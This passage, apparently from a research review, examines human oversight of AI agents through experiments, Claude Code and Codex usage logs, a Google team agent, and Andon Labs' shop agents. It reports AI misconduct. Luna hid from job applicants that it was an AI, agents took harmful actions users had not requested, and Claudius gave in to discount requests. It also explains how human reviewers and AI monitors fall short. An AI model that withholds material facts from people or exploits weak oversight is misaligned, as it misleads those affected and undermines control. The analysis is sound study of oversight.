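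Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average also doesn't show how much carefulness varies between people. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or a seventh of them may have read every prompt while the rest read none. The second explanation is plausible given the model by Huang and colleagues, in which slight differences in how well people can check lead to sharply different behavior. If it is correct, a firm could give the review work to its careful readers.

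Replacing people with an automated check would help with dangerous commands but much less with informal influence. The check looks for actions such as deleting a database or publishing private code. It isn't meant to block an invoice agent from listing only three of 20 suppliers or describing a surcharge as an overcharge. The user would also rely on two systems from the same vendor and have fewer occasions to look at what either does.

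### Cases where people stay careful

People can become less careful when an AI gives them better advice. In an earlier field experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review about 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. An algorithm recommended candidates, and each recruiter was randomly assigned better or worse recommendations. Recruiters who received better advice put in less effort and judged the candidates less accurately. Those who received worse advice spent longer on each résumé, followed the algorithm less automatically, and got better at working with it over time.

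This result goes beyond what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. In their model, a superior also checks less as her subordinate improves, but she still checks enough to be better off. The recruiters with the better algorithm seem to have reduced their checking more than its quality justified. The experiment tested a system that only recommended candidates, so it provides no direct evidence about an agent that also writes the memo and follows up on missing documents. It does suggest that an agent's visible mistakes help keep its reviewers alert, and that reviewers may become somewhat less alert when a firm upgrades to a better model.

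People's beliefs about how well an AI performs only partly explain how much work they delegate to it. In *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*, Buteau summarizes an experiment with company founders. Optimistic information about AI's performance raised their estimates of that performance by about 5 percentage points compared with pessimistic information, and raised their willingness to delegate work to AI alone by about 4 points. But founders who agreed on how well AI performed still differed widely in what they would delegate. The experiment measured what founders said they would do, so it is weak evidence of what they would actually let an agent do. Even if a firm tells its managers an agent's exact error rate, some will probably check its work far more than others.

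Social considerations may account for some of these differences. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) examines teams in which an AI can edit text, choose images and send messages to its human partner. It argues that delegating to an AI has fewer interpersonal drawbacks, because people have no relationship or standing to protect. For example, a manager who gives a colleague a tedious task may have to return the favor, which she wouldn't have to do for an agent. The paper also cautions that heavy delegation alone does not show that people have become careless, since they may be sensibly giving the AI tasks it does well.

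How carefully people check may also depend on the kind of request. Anthropic reports that, in real use, people reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual commands. People may pay more attention to a plan because reviewing it involves considering what they want, while a single command is mostly an interruption. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

### Keeping the right to refuse without using it

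People in both 2026 experiments kept their full formal authority. Any tester could have refused the dangerous command, and any manager could have corrected every error. The AI did not argue with them or hide anything. But testers refused less often after many harmless prompts, and managers corrected errors less often under a particular label. Using Aghion and Tirole's terms, Wiles and colleagues write that the manager remains the final approver, but real authority may shift to whoever drafted the document if the label makes her less willing to check it.

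People can also shift responsibility for mistakes to an agent. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares a tool to a spreadsheet. If a spreadsheet contains a mistake, the person using it thinks that she made it, but if her firm called the spreadsheet Steve, she might come to think that Steve did. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, quotes a manager at a firm where people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

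Blaming Kevin has no consequences for Kevin. A firm can retrain a human employee, withhold a bonus or move the person to another job, which gives the employee a reason to be careful. Another manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody was going to give the AI a poor performance review, but that a mistake was "not on you as a human" either. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that arises when people assign responsibility to a system that cannot bear it, while the firm can hold only people to account. The confusion may be common. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when more autonomous AI systems go wrong.

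The experiment does not show whether managers checked less because they felt less responsible, since they divided up the responsibility only after finishing their review. A manager who had found few errors might have assigned more of the responsibility to the AI to excuse herself. Wiles favors the explanation that managers checked less because they felt less responsible. She told HRD that they did not necessarily think the work was good, but felt that "it's already not my job".

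The extra requests for review can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the newest version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues call them a "hot potato" effect and point out that asking for another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone. But managers in the subgroup typically caught well under half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right decision. The AI employee label also brought their requests more closely into line with how many errors they had missed.

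Whether the additional reviews make up for the weaker checking depends on how many errors the second reviewer catches, which the experiment did not observe. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the average share that managers in these firms caught under the AI tool label. Half of the managers in that group asked for a second review, so the two stages together would catch about 49% of the errors. Under the AI employee label, the first manager catches only 30%, but 72% of managers ask for a second review, so the total would also be about 49%. The firm would lose no accuracy but would use more staff time. If the label also affects the second reviewer, so that they catch only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 45%.

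A firm can also make refusal harder without removing the right to refuse. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) collects workers' accounts of AI systems that allocate shifts and resources, and concludes that these systems "made compliance the default and deviation costly". Workers could previously ask a manager or colleague for an exception, but now had fewer such conversations. These accounts are not experimental results, but they add a reason for following an agent's recommendations that neither experiment tested. A manager may follow a recommendation because she has stopped reading them, but she may also read it, disagree, and follow it anyway because she would have to justify a different decision to others.

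Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give each agent a human owner who answers for its work, and set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. Their experiment tested neither measure. Naming an owner would make someone formally responsible, but that person could still approve the agent's work without reading it, as the testers did with its commands.

### What short experiments leave out

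A manager who had actually worked with ALEX-3 for six months would know much more about it than the participants could. They only read a paragraph describing those six months, had no record of its good or bad work, and afterward returned to jobs without ALEX-3. Someone who works with an agent can learn which vendors' invoices it handles badly, check those closely, and pass the rest. She would check a smaller share of invoices overall but might keep as much control over payments.

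Experience only helps people check an agent's work if they find out about its mistakes. If an agent schedules a payment twice, someone in accounts will probably tell the agent and the manager who signed. If it leaves a good supplier off a list, perhaps nobody will ever complain. Over several months, a manager could become more careful about the first kind of mistake and less careful about the second. Neither experiment gave participants a chance to learn from either kind.

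Mistakes would also be rarer in practice. Wiles and colleagues needed many errors in a few documents to measure accuracy within 20 minutes. A good invoice agent might make one serious mistake in several hundred invoices, so a manager who read every invoice would find no serious mistakes on most days. Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command among many harmless ones, is closer to this, and its testers caught a much smaller share. But approving commands and editing budgets are such different tasks that rarity may not be why they caught fewer.

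The decline within a coding session also doesn't show what would happen the next day. The testers might have started again at 17% after a night's sleep, or stayed near 5%. This matters for Oberman's model, in which the long-term level of reliance depends on how much of it fades between rounds. Bringing the same testers back a day and then a week later would give a first estimate of how quickly reliance fades.

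Both experiments measured reliance on the agent, not dependence on it. The managers could still have written the budgets themselves, and the testers could have stopped using the agent without losing anything. Dependence in Emerson's sense grows as alternatives to the agent disappear, which takes longer than an afternoon experiment can capture.

Trials inside firms could track such changes. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), registered in July 2026, studies a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI coworkers on their own knowledge. Half of the employees receive credit for the agents they create, through recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities. In a second part of the trial, the firm combines similar agents in some cases, chosen at random. The trial could show how much knowledge people hand over when their employer rewards them for it. Crozier's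 maintenance workers had good reason to refuse to hand over theirs. To learn whether colleagues come to depend on these agents, the firm would also have to record how often people check the agents' answers and whom they ask when an agent is unavailable.

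## Usage records of how much people delegate to agents

The testers in Anthropic's experiment used a coding agent for one session, on work that was not their own. Vendors' logs cover months of people using such agents on real projects. They record what people delegate, approve and interrupt, but not whether anyone read a command before approving it.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code to study how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts on a request until it finishes, asks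 a question or is stopped by the user.

One interpretation is that people's trust in agents grows faster than their checking. They stop approving each action, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that people move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next action when the agent asks for approval. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, which suggests that those users were following the work.

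The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users watch agents more closely. The rate of interruptions and the share of sessions that run automatically both roughly doubled. If people mostly interrupt automatic sessions, twice as many of those sessions would produce about twice as many interruptions, even with no closer watching. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. These users may also have differed from others from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day.

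Interruptions are also only a small part of how people supervise an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The share of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, and users objected in these ways about as often in those sessions. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, although early adopters who publish their logs may be more attentive than most users.

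People can object only to problems they notice. Baumann and colleagues also ran an automated security scan on the code that developers accepted. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in changes written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.12 in changes written by people and 0.15 in joint work. The tasks may have differed, so the higher rate may not be because the agent wrote more of the code. Few other usage records have any evidence on whether delegation turned out well.

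The two datasets differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the open-source sessions, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Aghion and Tirole assume in their model that an uninformed subordinate admits it, and the lower figure gives more reason to doubt that an AI agent would do so.

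In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers reported that they kept monitoring agents after delegating work and wanted check-ins at the points where they had seen agents go wrong. For example, those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for were more likely to want a check-in when an agent departed from its plan. The amount of autonomy also varied much more between developers than between activities, so an average may describe few developers well.

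The longest uninterrupted runs also grew. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. But the trend describes a small group of ambitious users, since the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

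Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a manager should supervise a subordinate less as the subordinate improves. These figures don't show whether the staff reduced their checking by the right amount.

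People may also supervise agents least on the work that is hardest to follow. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, though a person may have reviewed the finished work out of Anthropic's view.

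### How one approval becomes permanent

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it considers a sign that many click through by reflex. But if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share. The approval rate doesn't show how many harmful commands people approve, which is needed to distinguish reflex from judgment. Anthropic measured this in an experiment with 1,053 testers.

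The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, although some rejections may only have been requests for a revision. People who ask an agent for a plan may also be those who most want to review one.

Users can set a standing rule that lets an agent act without asking permission each time. When Claude Code asks to run a command, such as one that tests a program, the user can answer "yes", "no", or "yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the last answer saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project, whereas permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. A quick decision to allow a command can therefore still apply months later, with no further prompt to remind the user of it.

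The rule also covers more than the user saw when she agreed to it, because it specifies only how a command begins. The command that runs a project's tests, for example, runs whatever those tests contain that day, and the agent may have rewritten them. A rule for an interpreter (a program, such as Python, that executes other code) is broader still, because the agent can write any program and run it.

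As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for such commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. Even in the second case, nearly a quarter of all users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands. A quarter of sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks.

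Some of this growth occurs because old rules stay in force. A user who wrote one rule in January still counts in June unless she deletes it, so the share could rise even if people became no more trusting. But the rule still gives the agent permission, whatever she now thinks. A finance manager might tell her invoice agent to stop asking about bills under $500 from regular vendors after weeks of approving them without reading. The rule turns her habit into the agent's formal authority. Jia Tan likewise had influence in the XZ project before receiving formal rights there. Because a rule, unlike a habit, leaves a written record, growing permissions are a practical warning sign.

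### Automatic review as the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions in this mode, and recent versions also use it by default on other plans. Users can switch back to manual approval. The agent also goes back to asking for their approval if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

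How much supervision auto mode removes depends on what the user was doing before. A user who read every command loses that careful human check unless she switches back. Auto mode adds a check for a user who had a blanket rule allowing Python, because it suspends the broadest standing rules while it is on.

Anthropic supports the change with usage records. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is likely to do more damage. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the work rather than in how it was reviewed.

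The new default also makes future logs weaker evidence of how much people trust the agent. When manual approval was the default, users had to choose automatic approval, so the rise in its use from 20% to over 40% of sessions was some evidence of trust. Now sessions use automatic approval unless the user changes the setting, so its share will rise whether or not people trust the agent more.

An employer can make this choice for all its employees. Garner Health used a central setting to make auto mode the default for its 550 employees. In a log of individual users, this would look like hundreds of people choosing to delegate more. The log would not show who at the company decided to change the default, or whether anyone had reviewed the agent's work first.

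### Who decides what in a coding session

Approvals show whether people let an agent act, but not who chose the action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

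People thus kept most control over goals, which fits their readiness to reject plans. But execution decisions can affect the outcome as much as plans do. If a manager asks an agent to write a program that compares invoices with purchase orders, the agent may choose the price difference at which the program flags an invoice. A classifier would probably count that as one small execution decision among dozens.

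The 70% may also overstate how much people decided for themselves. In the autonomy study, the agent's most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches it had proposed. If the classifier counts that choice as the person's decision, the figure leaves out the agent's role in setting the options, as the count of final choices in *Atria Dawn* did.

Users rated as experts at the task delegated more per prompt, with each prompt leading to 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for novices. Among users rated intermediate or higher, 28% to 33% of sessions ended in success verified by evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, compared with 15% among novices. Part of this relationship may come from the method, since the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely users gave instructions and whether they corrected the agent. Because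 the study compares different sessions and does not follow people over time, it cannot show whether experts who delegate this much lose their skill, which is the danger in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

### Records from OpenAI

The closest comparable record from another company covers Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), written entirely by employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, reports that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that an AI classifier estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

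The paper separates individual customers, users at organizations and OpenAI's own staff:

| June 2026 | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex users who ran several tasks at once during the week | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Codex users who used a saved skill during the week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

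Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point in the week. The heaviest 1% of users ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day. Someone who watched one agent at a time for eight hours could follow only about 11% of that work live and would have to rely mostly on reviewing results. The study did not measure how well people reviewed the work they delegated.

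Delegation can also spread through a firm quickly. In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work through Codex. The share reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. The model by Huang and colleagues predicts this kind of sudden switch when an AI becomes slightly better. But OpenAI was also running training sessions and urging its staff to use Codex, which may explain the increase. OpenAI staff also have unlimited use and know the technology unusually well, so they are a poor guide to the average firm.

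A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, such as how a team formats its monthly report. Because people can read these instructions, they can more easily do without the agent, but staff who have stopped doing the task may lack the practice to follow them.

### Deference in conversations

People can also let an AI make judgments for them without giving it permission to act. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. They also looked for users who treated the AI's judgment as superior to their own, or who couldn't function in daily life without the AI.

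Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations involved severely distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 severely distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 severely distorted actions. One in 2,500 showed severe dependency. Mild forms of the three distortions were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 1% of those about business and finance.

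Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only when it leads people to believe something false or act against their values. Following a good doctor's advice does a patient no harm, and the same may be true of a manager who follows an accurate invoice agent. Users also deferred without being pushed. They asked what to do, requested finished messages and usually accepted the answers with little objection, so the AI gained influence over them without having to seek it.

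The low rates are little evidence about reliance at work, because the researchers first screened out conversations with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones, and judged each remaining conversation separately. A manager who has approved an agent's memos for six months without reading them might never write anything that a classifier would mark as dependency.

Oberman assumes that reliant users approve of an AI more. Consistent with this, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more positive ratings than average. This does not test his assumption, because users may simply have liked being agreed with, and the users who left ratings may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues also found that an AI model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the answer with more potential for distortion higher. Training on such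 scores could therefore encourage deference without anyone intending it.

Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false and acted on it. If managers respond the same way, an agent would lose approval for a payment its manager regretted, but not for a memo that gave her a false belief about a vendor.

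## Observations of agents working in teams and running shops

Interviews can show some of how colleagues rearrange their work around an agent, which usage logs do not capture. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent at Google that took part in team chats, shared documents and bug trackers but had no authority over anyone. The company Andon Labs let agents manage whole shops, first in offices and later on a San Francisco street. The Google agent changed what its colleagues noticed and discussed, even though its rights were modest. The shop agents had much wider rights but often did what other people wanted.

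### An agent in more than 20 teams

The Google agent, called Team Agent, had its own service account, so a team could give it access the same way they would give access to a new colleague. It replied when someone tagged it, and it also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and commented on documents without being asked. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory. Members signed a consent agreement, an administrator chose which folders the agent could read, and anyone could hide a message from it by adding the tag #NoAgent.

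Over five months, more than 20 teams used the agent, which responded over 11,000 times. In June and July 2026, Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, most of them software engineers. They deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who did not. Some of the researchers had built the agent, but the interviewers had no part in its design. The developers saw only the findings and anonymized quotes.

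The agent influenced one decision by finding a forgotten document. A participant had posted a design document in a chat, where it got buried under other messages. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for "a cool design doc". The agent brought up the forgotten document, and it was approved.

The agent had no say in the approval, but it engaged in option-setting by choosing which design the lead looked at. The result was probably good for the team, since a useful proposal was finally considered. But the participant did not say how many other documents would have fitted the request, and anyone whose design remained unseen would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had passed it over. The secretaries Mechanic described, who could decide who met with the chair, had similar influence.

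The agent also directed people's attention and effort. It told one participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the participant welcomed the correction. It asked two people who were dominating the discussion in a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs, which only added noise because vice presidents don't fix bugs.

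The agent's suggestions could be awkward to refuse. When colleagues debated something in a chat, it sometimes proposed that they meet to discuss it. One participant said this created a "social obligation", because someone then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague even though neither of them had wanted to meet.

Some people changed how they spoke. The agent sent a member of one team a private message objecting to a sarcastic joke it had taken seriously. Another participant began to feel a "need to be super positive all the time" so that the agent would not complain. The agent could not discipline anyone, so its messages seem to have influenced people by making them feel watched. One participant compared it to "big brother", although Qadri and colleagues note that the agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems already did.

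The agent influenced colleagues even when it didn't help them. One participant described a "bystander effect" in which the agent reacted to a request for help in a group chat and colleagues then kept quiet because they assumed someone was dealing with it. This didn't require anyone to trust the agent or value its answer. If the pattern lasted, people who stopped answering questions might also stop being known as the ones to ask, and the team would then depend more on the agent. The interviews contain no evidence that any team reached that point.

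People also took some decisions out of the agent's reach. One participant described moving sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to private chats without the agent. This limited the agent's influence over hiring, but people can make such a move for several reasons, so it is an ambiguous sign of how much influence an agent has. It could also mean that a colleague who relied on the agent for summaries of the team's work would unknowingly get a less complete account.

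### Colleagues who resisted the agent

Many of the same people showed the agent little respect. They called it a "talkative intern" and a "failing apprentice", and one compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. A participant who had learned "not to trust it" began ignoring it early on. Another felt obliged to watch everything it did, the opposite of the growing reliance in Oberman's model.

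The agent's mistakes were easy to see. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it cited old or speculative notes in discussions as if they were settled. One morning, developers found a series of comments about supposed contradictions between documents that were just different versions. They spent time dealing with the comments but did not adopt the agent's view of the documents. At other times, it turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

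Several participants objected to an agent managing people at all. One said that colleagues did not want to be "babysat", and another called feedback "a manager thing" that should never come from an agent. A third wanted people to keep making decisions because the company paid them to do so. Others wanted the agent to be more assertive. One manager thought it might be useful for the agent to criticize the manager's own behavior in the team chat when no colleague was willing to.

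The agent also lacked the goodwill people extend to a new colleague. One participant observed that people take time to explain things to a junior member who needs help, but expect an agent to be useful at once. Members of teams that saw the agent as their own experiment tended to forgive its failures, while a participant who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented even its offers of help. The same software could therefore have much less influence in one team than in another.

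Interviews probably make resistance easier to detect than influence. An engineer remembers a morning that the agent ruined, but may never learn that its summary of a long discussion left out the best objection. The interviewers asked everyone to recall a time when the agent had harmed the team and a time when it had helped, but neither question would reveal an effect that the participant had not noticed.

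The participants had also had little time to form habits. Four of the 17 had used the agent for only a week, another four for a month, and four for the full five months. The researchers interviewed each person once and did not check the accounts against the chat logs. A participant's report that colleagues stopped answering requests is good evidence that the mechanism can occur in a real team, but it doesn't show how often it occurred. To find a lasting shift, researchers would have to follow the same teams and compare who answered requests before the agent arrived, soon afterward and a year later.

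### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Some participants thought the agent had started with too much freedom. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Two teams had already set similar limits. One treated the agent as a new hire and kept it to low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where people could correct its mistakes. The other used it only in contained settings that a participant called a "walled garden".

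Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers build in this gradual approach. The team would set tight limits on what an agent could do unprompted, then loosen them as the agent proved competent. For example, a finance department could at first let its invoice agent only draft memos, then let it schedule payments under $500, and later larger ones.

This safeguard is sensible because it limits the damage an agent can do while people know least about it. It also gives a team a reason for each new permission and a chance to refuse it.

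An agent that earns autonomy through useful work also gains trust, whether or not it deserves it. Jia Tan earned rights in the XZ project this way, and the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, could not tell Jia Tan's intentions from the record of useful work.

An agent's clean record is weak evidence of reliability if its reviewer misses many mistakes. Suppose an invoice agent makes a mistake on 5% of invoices, and its manager will give it more authority if she finds no mistakes in the first 100. If she catches every mistake, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of passing. If she catches 41% of them, as the managers in the AI tool group did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, its chance rises to about 13%. If she catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the agent passes about half the time. Those rates come from quite different tasks and are only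 illustrative, but a careless reviewer will promote a bad agent far more often than a careful one will, and will believe that the agent earned the promotion.

Promoting an agent tends to weaken the evidence for the next decision about promoting it. For example, once an agent schedules small payments on its own, the manager sees fewer of them and finds fewer mistakes, so the agent's record looks even better.

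Experience with human newcomers may mislead someone judging an agent. People who do easy tasks well can often manage somewhat harder ones. One participant said that Team Agent did some things very well and others very badly, and that this combination was unusual in humans. The agent once found a bug in a way that another participant thought no person would have tried, yet it could not tell a debate from a quarrel. Its success at finding bugs was therefore poor evidence of how well it judged people.

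A firm could keep most of the benefit by granting autonomy separately for each kind of task and letting each permission expire unless someone renews it after a new check. It would also have to decide what happens when the vendor changes the model, because the account would keep permissions granted on the basis of the old model's performance. None of the interviewed teams is reported to have tried this, and it would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

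### Luna, an agent in charge of a shop

Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave in realistic settings, gave an agent named Luna wide authority from the start. The company leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and asked Luna to run it at a profit, with internet access, a corporate card and $100,000 to spend, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, described letting Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 1, 2026. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and supervised the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. People did the physical work, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

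Luna also chose the attendants. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. With some applicants, it disclosed that it was an AI only when asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the listing would probably deter good applicants before they had read about the role. This was influence through control of information, because applicants decided whether to apply without knowing a fact that Luna expected to matter to them.

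Andon Labs kept some of the authority. It is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which the company qualified with "For now." Luna's post, *On Running a Real Business*, said that Luna "technically" had the power to fire people but would not use it lightly.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance rule. *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the rule called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the violations continued. But Luna lost track of the rule for months, until someone at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own guidelines and reconsider whether the worker was a good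 fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Sources disagree about what happened in the months before the dismissal. The Next Web reports that Luna issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training, while Goryachev writes that it let every late arrival pass without a warning. NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026), published a week before the announcement, also described a manager that never criticized lateness and approved every request for time off.

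Either way, the dismissal is weak evidence of an agent taking control over people. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) quotes Andon Labs acknowledging that Luna "needed a nudge from us", and Goryachev quotes Andon Labs describing the case as "a single event". The nudge probably affected Luna's answer too, because asking a manager to reread the attendance rule and reconsider whether a frequently late worker is a good fit makes dismissal the obvious reply. If a log recorded only who made the recommendation, its readers would attribute to Luna a decision that people had largely set up.

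The review that followed does show how an agent in Luna's position could gain real authority. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company would intervene if Luna decided something illegal or unethical, but that he saw nothing of the kind here. A reviewer who applies only that test will approve many decisions she would not have made herself, which leaves the agent to decide anything within the bounds of law and ethics. Petersson also thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, so in this case Luna seems mainly to have delayed the firing.

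Luna had little influence over the people it supervised. One employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about Luna's failure to make the shop profitable than about the dismissal. NBC Palm Springs reported that Luna had contributed to losses of roughly $62,000.

Yet the shop depended on Luna to sell anything. Two doctors who visited in June found the agent offline, and nobody had authorized the employee on duty to take cash, a card or an online payment. Buying two mugs took the doctors about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could presumably have handled the payment. The way the company had assigned the right to take payments made Luna hard to do without, regardless of how well it did its job.

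Andon Labs had unusual reasons to tolerate such problems. It set up the shop to learn how agents fail, and said it had never expected a profit. An ordinary owner might have taken back the corporate card after the first few months, so Luna's long stay in charge isn't evidence that it had become hard to remove. Publicity may have been another reason, since Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup behind it. Andon Labs' candor about the nudge makes its account more credible, but one shop with a handful of staff can't show how often an agent in charge would shape its owners' decisions.

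The company has also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When it suggested using a high-speed oven, the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the baristas put Mona's strange orders on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Staff who walk past that shelf every day are unlikely to approve the next order without reading it. But they could not display an omission this way, such as a supplier that an agent wrongly left off a list.

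### Staff who influenced a shop agent

Before Andon Market, Andon Labs had worked with Anthropic on a shop agent that people could easily influence. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in 2025, when a version of its Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, and took staff requests over Slack.

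Anthropic's employees had no right to set prices, but they talked Claudius into offering numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

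In this case, people had informal influence over an agent that held the formal authority. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same arrangement at AI and AI-adjacent companies, where agents made all the business decisions for seven vending machines and customers could make requests over Slack.

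For a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Whatever persuades one agent may therefore also persuade the agent a firm uses to supervise it.

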